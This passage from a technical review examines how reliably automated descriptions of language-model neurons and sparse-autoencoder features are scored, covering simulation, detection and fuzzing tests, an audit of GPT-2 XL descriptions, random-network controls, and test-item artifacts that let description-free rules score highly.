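The texts, neurons and descriptions in each column are the same, yet the prompted simulator gives scores about 38 per cent lower. This difference is roughly four times the difference between human and automatic descriptions. The order of the two columns does not change, so scores from one simulator can still be useful for comparing explainers. But the meaning of a cut-off such as 0.8 depends on the simulator.

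Bills and colleagues had similar evidence about GPT-4. They found that larger models were better simulators but that none matched people, so some of the low scores for GPT-2 XL must reflect GPT-4's weakness as a reader. (The section on detection and fuzzing describes a rule that never reads the description and still beats GPT-4's simulator.)

The simulator with the higher scores is not necessarily the better judge. Choi and colleagues warn that training may teach a simulator links between descriptions and activations that a person would not understand. In that case, 0.61 overstates how well a human reader could predict the neuron's activations. Their result that automatic descriptions beat human ones also needs some caution, because the automatic score comes from the best of 25 candidates, whereas the human expert tried about three descriptions per neuron and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron.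 Still, the automatic descriptions scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons with the prompted simulator, which was not used to choose them.

The third possibility, that a unit has no short description, is the hardest to establish, because someone could always find a better phrase. There are some signs of it. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, neurons that scored poorly with automatic descriptions also tended to score poorly with human ones, under both simulators. This suggests that some neurons are harder to describe, whoever writes the description, but it could also mean that both simulators struggle with the same kinds of pattern.

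Bills and colleagues looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer, instead of using single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations correlated better with the simulated ones. They repeated this process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

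GPT-4 can therefore write and use good descriptions for some units in this layer, so its limitations alone do not explain why the neurons score so badly. However, the procedure moves each direction towards GPT-4's predictions. This selects units that are easy for GPT-4 to describe, which may not be the ones that matter most in the model's computation. The score of 0.718 does not show that the layer's whole computation can be decomposed into such directions.

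Scores also dropped sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger subject models. Larger models may have more complicated neurons, but the result does not show whether the drop was caused by the neurons or by the explainer and simulator.

### How far a score depends on the excerpts

A low score may also be partly due to chance in sampling. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored about 250 SAE features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the differences between features' scores don't persist.

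| What changed | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The simulation score hardly depends on how a description is phrased, as one would want. But the differences between features do not persist when new examples are drawn. The averages do not show this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different text collections, even though the scores of individual features had almost no stable order.

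Choi and colleagues found much better agreement. When they rescored the chosen descriptions of 100 neurons on new excerpts, the new scores correlated highly with the old ones and differed by only 0.04 on average. Their test sets consisted mostly of the strongest activations in a huge collection of text, which are probably similar from one set to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens and drew activating examples at random. Van der Ben and colleagues' features may also have differed less in quality, which lowers the ICC even when each score is fairly accurate. Choi and colleagues' scores are thus more repeatable, but over a narrow range of very strong activations.

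Averaging scores over features reduces the sampling noise, but the result depends on how much weight each feature gets. Zhang and Wang measured how activation is spread over the features of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. They report that the features with the largest share of activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. A plain average gives these features almost no weight, so it can make an SAE look easier to interpret than it is for someone who wants to explain what the model does with a particular text.

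## An audit of the highest-scoring GPT-2 XL descriptions

A low simulation score has several possible causes, but a high one should mean the description is good. Huang and colleagues, at Stanford University, tested this on the best-scoring descriptions that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored 0.8 or more (OpenAI had put the number at over 1,000) and drew 300 at random. One test checks whether a description predicts when its neuron is active, and the other checks whether the model uses neurons to handle the concepts their descriptions name. Huang and colleagues discussed the evaluation framework with William Saunders and Henk Tillman, who co-wrote the OpenAI study.

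### Descriptions as sets of strings

The first test turns each description into a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other phrases, so in practice a finite sample has to do. A correct description satisfies

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

for every test string q. Here a(q) is the neuron's activation on the string, and ⟦E⟧ is the set of strings that the description E covers.

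The test uses two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. These sentences expose false positives, where the description fits but the neuron is inactive. For the second, Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the description. A string that does not fit is a false negative. When the researchers checked the sentences by hand, over 95 per cent were valid. Most mistakes concerned spelling, which GPT-3.5 cannot access directly because it processes text as whole tokens, so the researchers used a small program to sort those cases.

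The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with randomly chosen neurons, F1 was 0.00. The descriptions are therefore far better than randomly assigned ones, but the neurons were inactive on about a third of the strings that fit their descriptions. The table shows typical errors.

| Description | Fits, neuron active | Fits, neuron inactive | Neuron active, does not fit |
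|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| color-related words | violet and pink | magenta | a sentence about opening a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | themselves | herself | a sentence about a doorknob |

Some errors follow a pattern. A neuron described as "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it did not activate for had no "on" before them. The description gives the most obvious kind of word but leaves out the preposition.

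Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 descriptions with false negatives. At least six of the neurons responded to the opposite of what their descriptions named, such as "above" for a description about the word "below". To test a neuron described as responding to small or minor changes, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact". The neuron's activations were similar for both sentences in a pair.

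Most false negatives had no clear relation to the description, yet formed coherent concepts of their own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* argues that giving such a neuron a single description produces vague generalisations. For example, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly responding to only one thing. The texts that strongly activated it fell into several groups, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

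### How a wrong description can score 1

Descriptions with simulation scores above 0.8 can still have an F1 of 0.56. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If both years appear equally often in a test, the neuron is inactive on half of the strings that fit the description, so precision is 0.5.

The simulation test uses five top excerpts, which contain "2000", and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

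1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If 0.1 per cent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that the random excerpts include one of them is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the random excerpts do not reveal the error, and the description can get a perfect score. It would take about 690 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding one "2001".

The argument leaves out the top excerpts, which could also contain "2001", since years often occur near one another. But one such error lowers the score only slightly. If each top excerpt contains one "2000" and a single "2001" appears in the test, the description predicts six active tokens, five of them correctly. By the approximation r ≈ √(precision × recall), the score is √(5/6), or 0.91. It takes three such errors to bring the score below 0.8.

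EleutherAI expects this problem to become more severe as SAE features become sparser and more specific.

The "2000 and 2001" example explains low precision but not a recall of 0.50, which can result from how the top excerpts are chosen. If a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and half as strongly to names of websites, its top excerpts may contain only days. A description that omits the websites then fits all the top excerpts, and random excerpts will seldom include a website name.

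### How far the figures depend on the audit's rules

The audit counts any activation above zero as activity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the same definition, so this is an accepted convention. However, it gives weak activations much more weight than simulation scoring does. An activation at 1 per cent of the neuron's peak would round to 0 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 10, but in the audit it counts as much as the peak. Counting weak activations this way probably lowers recall, because descriptions are based on strong activations. It can also raise precision, because any slight response to a fitting word counts as a success.

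The F1 of 0.00 for random pairings suggests that these weak activations are not just background noise. If GPT-2 XL's neurons were slightly above zero on much ordinary text, a random neuron would be active on many of the strings that fit the description, and F1 would be much higher.

Precision and recall also depend on how the two sets of sentences are built. The first set gives every string on GPT-3.5's list the same weight, which lets the audit catch the "2001" error but means that 0.64 is not the precision one would find in ordinary text. If "2000" were ten times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, the imagined description's precision would be 0.91 instead of 0.5.

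The recall formula, as Huang and colleagues write it, pools both sets, so the result depends on their relative sizes. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be active on 13 of 20 sentences written to fit its description, while only 30 per cent of the strings that activate it in the text collection fit. With 20 such strings from the collection, recall is (13 + 6) / (13 + 20), or 0.58. With 100, it is (13 + 30) / (13 + 100), or 0.38. The collection alone would give 0.30. The audit provides strong evidence that many high-scoring descriptions are wrong, but its recall and F1 are specific to its test sets.

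Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. All 300 descriptions scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship that exists over the full range. With 300 neurons, the standard error is about 0.06, so −0.1 is weak evidence of a negative relationship. The figure does suggest that a description scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82. The audit included no low-scoring descriptions, so it can't show whether a score of 0.8 is better than one of 0.2.

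Huang and colleagues then tested whether groups of neurons would fit a description better than single neurons. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, to separate strings that fit the description from those that didn't. Each group contained either random neurons or the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the one being tested. The table gives mean F1.

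| Neurons | No probe, 1 neuron | Probe, 1 neuron | Probe, 2 | Probe, 4 | Probe, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Chosen by description | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The advantage of choosing neurons by their descriptions shrinks from 0.31 with one neuron to 0.04 with sixteen. Huang and colleagues infer that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. But in the random row, a probe on sixteen arbitrary neurons also recovers much of a concept, and more than a probe on the supposedly matching neuron alone. Information about a concept is thus available in many neurons, which makes it harder to argue that one neuron represents it.

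### Interchange interventions

The second test swaps activations between two inputs, called the source and the base. For a neuron whose description is "years", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation z at a chosen token.
2. Run the model on the base, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron's activation at that token to z. Everything else proceeds as usual.
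3. Compare the model's next token with the one it gives for the source.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. If it remains 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the swap has the expected result:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[τ(M with a ← z, on base b) = τ(M on source s)],

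where τ extracts the relevant behaviour from the model's output, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they do not.

Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that together cover 27 per cent of the published descriptions, and wrote two tasks for each. One number task is to convert miles to kilometres, one verb task is to change "play" to "played" after a phrase about the past, and one location task is to name the capital of a country. Each task uses 256 pairs of inputs and at least 30 strings that GPT-2 XL handles correctly, so a failure cannot be explained by the model being unable to do the task.

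Swapping one neuron at a time was unlikely to work, so the test swaps groups. It ranks the neurons in one or more layers by how confidently their descriptions name the concept, then swaps the top K per cent together, with K between 1 and 100. The two comparison groups are the same size, one chosen at random and the other made up of the neurons whose activations best distinguish the concept's tokens from other tokens in the test inputs.

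On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. For numbers they did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or capitals would therefore gain almost nothing from choosing neurons by description.

The comparison somewhat favours the activation method, which selects neurons on the test inputs themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from other text. The descriptions' failure to beat random selection is more informative. For rare concepts, the scarcity of relevant descriptions partly explains this failure. Only 0.3 per cent of the descriptions concern time expressions. If the tested layers have a similar share, even the top 1 per cent of neurons must consist mostly of neurons whose descriptions do not mention time. Numbers, the one exception to the poor results, account for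 13 per cent of the descriptions, more than any other concept. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because verbs account for 9 per cent and still show no benefit.

This result is compatible with the rough agreement that Atkinson and Feucht report between correlation and ablation scoring, because a description can get a high ablation score even if the neuron plays no part in how the model handles the named concept.

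### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as a description would predict. Swapping a whole layer did have an effect, most clearly in the first layer, where the 20 per cent of neurons (1,280 of 6,400) whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. In middle and later layers, only swaps across several consecutive layers had an effect.

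Swapping one neuron may therefore fail because the description is wrong, or because the neuron is one of a thousand that carry the same information and changing it alone has no effect. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

SAE features looked like a possible replacement, but Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB* that they were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task. Distributed alignment search, which is trained with supervision to find a combination of neurons that carries a given variable, did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the same benchmark, still evaluates such methods by intervening and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. The reasoning behind the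 interchange test has therefore held up better than the assumption that the test should swap single neurons.

The outcome of a causal test also depends on what counts as success. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models and checked whether this promoted the tokens associated with each feature. Strongly amplifying a feature that is active on "primary" made the model repeat the word "school". They count this as a failure because the aim was to produce "primary". But the model continued as if the preceding word had been "primary", which is close to the result sought in an interchange test. A feature can represent the described concept in the input without making the model more likely to output it.

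Descriptions that predict activations better may not score better on causal tests either. In *FADE* (2025), adding worked examples to the prompt that generates descriptions improved activation-based scores but had no significant effect on the paper's causal measure.

### Vague wording

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing whether each string fits the description, and GPT-4's wording often leaves this unclear. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. If the neuron is active only on periods, the description's precision is 1 if it covers only periods, but one third if it also covers question marks and exclamation marks and the test has equal numbers of all three. The neuron's activations can't be used to determine which score is right, because the ambiguity is in the description's wording.

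More than 30 per cent of the published descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues cite "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza ingredients, Italian food in general, or both. People usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by asking the speaker what they meant, but readers of the 300,000 stored descriptions can't do that.

Scoring a description therefore always requires interpreting it. In simulation scoring, GPT-4 interprets the description when it predicts activations. In the audit, GPT-3.5 interpreted it by listing examples and judging strings, and the researchers then removed ambiguous sentences. Removing them makes the remaining judgements more reliable, but the reported errors then provide little information about the borderline cases that a real user would meet.

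Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be a better medium for these explanations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check of a similar idea, in which language models translated descriptions of SAE features into regular expressions (exact, searchable text patterns). About half of the descriptions had an F1 of at least 99.5 per cent. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, with high recall and low precision.

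That is much better than the average F1 of 0.56 for GPT-2 XL, but regular expressions suit descriptions of particular words and spellings. In the 2023 audit, such descriptions also had higher precision than the others, at 0.78 against 0.62. A feature for sarcasm has no obvious regular expression, and when a model translates "related to" into an exact pattern, the result still depends on how the phrase is interpreted.

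### Later checks

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* rescored OpenAI's descriptions for 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from three layers rather than for high simulation scores. The study generated ten texts from each description and compared the neuron's average activation on them with its average on 1,000 control texts. The mean AUC was 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.56 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. By this measure, typical descriptions contain only a little information. The measure disadvantages neurons that respond to a single word, because it averages activation over texts of up to 512 tokens.

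The study's own method produces five descriptions per neuron. Their average AUC was almost the same, at 0.65, while the best of the five scored 0.85. Having five attempts explains part of that increase, since the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65, compared with an average of 0.52. The best of a neuron's own five descriptions still scored 0.20 higher than the best of five from other neurons, which supports the idea that one description often covers only part of what a neuron responds to.

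Descriptions of newer units did not score better in this test. Those from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.55 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.57 for SAE features in GPT-2 Small, and 0.58 for SAE features in Gemma 2. The SAE figures may be too low because the study's formula counts ties as failures instead of half-successes. A tie occurs, for example, when a sparse feature is inactive on both a generated text and a control text.

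Repeating the 2023 audit on newer models would require a different definition of activity. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, negative activations can be as meaningful as positive ones. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose activations are highest on texts that mention the east coast and lowest on texts about places in the Pacific Northwest. A rule that counts only values above zero would miss the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

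*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to search for counterexamples to the claim that a feature represents reasoning, rather than sampling strings that fit the description. The model writes texts without reasoning that might activate the feature, and rewords reasoning texts that did activate it to see whether the activation disappears. One clear counterexample can show that the claim is too strong, but a search designed to find failures can't measure how common they are in ordinary text.

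## Detection, fuzzing and the controls they need

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, and simulating each one token by token is slow. In 2024 EleutherAI proposed two faster tests, detection and fuzzing, in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about short passages. Researchers now use both to compare SAEs and the methods that describe their features. However, a good score can also come from the structure of ordinary text or from how researchers assembled the test items, so the tests need controls.

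### Why EleutherAI looked for a replacement

Cost was one reason for the new tests. Simulation took about 24,000 prompt tokens for five passages, compared with about 700 for detection or fuzzing. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, scoring a million features on five passages each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either new test.

The other reason was that simulation is biased towards recall, so the description "the word stop" can score well for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

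Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also argue that simulation requires more detail than a description needs. In their view, a description should work as a classifier that separates passages on which the feature is active from passages on which it is not. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so a predictor that correctly identifies when the feature is active, and predicts its average active value each time, could capture most of the variance. For a rarely active feature, this share is about 1 / (1 + κ²), where κ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. The share is 80 per cent if κ is 0.5 but only 50 per cent if κ is 1, so the argument is weaker for features whose active values vary a lot relative to their mean.

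### How the tests work

In both tests, a language model called the scorer reads the description and five short passages in shuffled order and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. In detection, the passages are plain text, and 1 means the feature should be active somewhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are in brackets, and 1 means the description fits every bracketed token.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the two tasks with a description about positions in American football. In detection, the scorer should give 1 to a passage that mentions a tight end and 0 to a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, it should give 1 to the first passage if the brackets surround "tight end", and 0 to a football passage about line coaches if the brackets surround "about" and "men". A scorer could pass detection just by recognising the topic, but in fuzzing it must also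 identify which words fit the description.

Paulo and colleagues scored each feature's description on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. This exposes descriptions that fit only the strongest activations. One feature is active on "buffer" but also on "buffet", "buff" and "Buffy". A description written from its top examples mentioned only the concept of a buffer and scored 0.74 on detection, while one written from randomly chosen examples covered the other words too and scored 0.93. Random examples can also give worse descriptions. For a feature about food, they led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the top examples led to one that scored 0.89.

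The usual metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on items that should get 1 (called recall in detection) and its accuracy on items that should get 0. Balanced accuracy matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first version of detection used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. Some studies instead use AUC, computed from the scorer's confidence in each answer.

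### Random passages make weak counterexamples

The new tests are still biased towards recall. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and "stop" appears once in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. A hundred silent passages of 32 tokens each have only about a 27 per cent chance of containing "stop" at all. If one passage contains it, the description "the word stop" wrongly fits that passage, and balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.995. The same description would score 0.5 if every silent passage contained a "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

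Fuzzing has a similar weakness. To make the wrong items, Paulo and colleagues bracketed random tokens in activating passages, choosing only tokens on which the feature was inactive. These rarely include a second "stop", so the items mostly test whether the scorer can tell "stop" from unrelated words.

EleutherAI admits that its tests still favour recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Paulo and colleagues add that most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the text, so random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. Passages that activate similar features would be better counterexamples. EleutherAI tried this with features that write nearly the same direction back into the network, but put the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for features that are active together.

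Another criticism comes from Zhang and Wang, who want SAE features to form a set of "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. They point out that if a random sample contains no activation of a rare feature, a scorer that always answers "no" will make any description look perfect. Paulo and colleagues' version of detection avoids this problem because half of the passages activate the feature.

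Zhang and Wang also object that yes-or-no answers ignore how strongly a feature responds. For 80 synthetic features, they compared a correct description with one that swapped high and medium activations but covered the same inputs. Yes-or-no scoring gave the correct description the higher score for at most 22 features, compared with 67 for predicting activations on a graded scale. Their own test, DAME, in which the scorer ranks three passages with low, medium and high activation, did so for all 80. Yes-or-no scoring was almost bound to do poorly here, because both descriptions lead to the same yes-or-no answers. This weakness matters to someone who needs to predict how strongly a feature responds, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it is active.

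### Agreement with simulation, and two baselines

Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing and detection scores with simulation scores on 600 features of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The rank correlation was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is closer to simulation, as expected, because both depend on individual tokens. EleutherAI says it does not consider simulation a ground truth and uses the comparison only as a sanity check. Agreement with simulation doesn't show that the tests are valid, because overly broad descriptions score well on all three.

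The paper's baselines are more informative. The table gives median scores.

| Features and descriptions | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with their own descriptions | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| The same, with a smaller model as scorer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Features of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A random description scores at chance, so the scorer is using the descriptions. The real descriptions score about 0.25 higher, roughly half the distance from chance to a perfect score. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter scorer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowers scores by 0.05 to 0.07, so scores from different scorers are not directly comparable.

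EleutherAI had some doubts about fuzzing from the start. On individual GPT-2 features, fuzzing and detection mostly agreed on activating examples, but the scorer did badly on the wrongly marked ones. For descriptions written from random examples, the two tests' scores did not correlate. In the later paper, they had a correlation of 0.73 on features from a different model, so their agreement seems to depend on the set-up.

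It is also unclear how closely the scores match what people want from a description. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that human experts' descriptions scored worse on these tests than those from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing and scoring features. The experts may have missed patterns that the software found. But EleutherAI points out that people don't always write with these tests in mind, and descriptions people find good might need a different scoring method.

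### SAEs trained on random networks

A random description is a control for the scorer, but it does not show whether the described feature reflects anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

They used language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each size. An embedding is the vector a language model uses to represent a token before its first layer.

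| Version | Weights | Same embedding each time a token occurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, apart from the embeddings | yes |
| Fully re-randomised | all random | yes |
| Initial | as they were before training | yes |
| Control | learned, but with random noise as input | no |

The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the learned ones, so the networks differ in what they have learned but not in the general size of their weights. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 of its features, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the descriptions. Their main measure was the AUC for fuzzing.

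In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The trained and random networks' scores differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The fifth version suggests a possible cause. In the random networks, every "stop" still begins with the same vector, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "stop" even in a network that has learned nothing. In the control, each occurrence of "stop" begins with fresh noise, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find. Heap and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but they suggest that random layers may preserve the sparse structure already in text, or may even add to it.

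They also checked whether the features were of the same kind. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation on its top examples. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that is active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it was usually lower and showed no such rise, so their features mostly responded to one word or a few.

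The fuzzing scores are therefore not wrong, and "the word stop" may be a good description of a feature in a random network. But a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found what the network learned to compute.

By contrast, researchers at Anthropic had found in 2023 that description scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This is consistent with the weaker effect in small Pythia models, though a one-layer model differs from Pythia-70M in more than size. A 2024 study of networks that model chess games also found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way particular words are in text, so a random network has less existing structure to preserve.

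Heap and colleagues' result is also compatible with the low score of 0.55 that Paulo and colleagues found for an SAE with random weights. Paulo and colleagues applied that untrained SAE to a trained network, whereas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained networks. Together, the experiments suggest that training the SAE is enough to produce features that are easy to describe, even if the network is untrained.

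### Scores from different samples and texts

The instability that van der Ben and colleagues found in simulation scores also affects detection and fuzzing. The table gives the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 when each feature's score stays about the same.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
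| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection is the steadier test. Its scores barely change when a description is paraphrased, and they stay mostly consistent when another model writes the description. But most of the differences between features' scores disappear when new activating examples are drawn from the same text collection. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, which would be 0.4 features on average if there were 250 features. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single run, for example to steer a model, could therefore have picked almost entirely different ones with another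 draw.

A low ICC across text collections is sometimes expected, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

They conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone, because its scores changed when only the wording of the description changed. That result is imprecise, since on Pythia-160M the 95 per cent interval for paraphrases runs from 0.03 to 0.50 and contains the whole interval for new examples. All of these results also come from one scorer and one layer per model.

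Average scores are much more stable than scores for individual features. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. Heap and colleagues base their findings on averages over 100 features, so unstable scores for individual features do not undermine them. But comparisons between SAEs often depend on small differences in the mean. The choice of text collection accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in detection scores for Apertus-8B, while the type of SAE accounted for 11 per cent, its largest share for any test. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws and reporting the ICC, with 0.5 as a minimum.

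### Rules that never read the description

Paulo and colleagues showed that a scorer does no better than chance with a random description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how high a score the items allow without any description. Chen used explanation-free rules, which base each answer on how the item was built and use neither the description nor the words of the passage.

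The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and test results. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and the 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for them. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five silent ones. Each passage is 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cuts the activating ones to centre the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91 per cent of them.

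The positions of the marked tokens reveal the correct answer. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, so it nearly always marks the ninth token. In a silent passage, it marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets the random generator each time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which rarely include the ninth. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

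The number of marks is another clue. Silent passages average 3.6 marks and activating passages 1.9, because the software bases the number on all active tokens for silent passages but only on the stronger ones for activating passages. Chen found similar clues in other data.

| Test items | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
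| | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | middle token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi's current default, 50 features | one fixed token not marked | 0.978 | not run |
| | number of marks | 0.944 | not run |

The newer Gemma runs use passages of 127 tokens in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle token is no longer a clue, but the number of marks still is. Current versions of Delphi mark the same token in every silent passage and in only 4 per cent of activating ones. Chen also found that ten of Delphi's 50 activating test passages come from the set shown to the explainer, so a description can score higher by happening to fit those ten.

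SAEBench, a benchmark that compares SAEs on eight metrics, avoids the problem with marks because it uses detection. Its passages are also centred on the strongest activation, but they contain no marks that rules of this kind could use.

There is a general limit on what such rules can achieve. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of marks on activating and silent passages, then for any rule that reads only the marks,

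balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV(P₊, P₋)).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. A designer could make them identical by copying the marks for each silent passage from a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test items that use it.

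### How much the rules prove

The figure of 0.979 depends partly on guesswork. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the website had used. If the positions in silent passages were in fact random, the middle token would be marked in about 21 per cent of them (3.6 / 17). The rule would then be right on about 79 per cent of silent passages and 97 per cent of activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.880. That is still above the scorers' average, but the rule would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The result for the number of marks is more certain because it does not depend on their positions.

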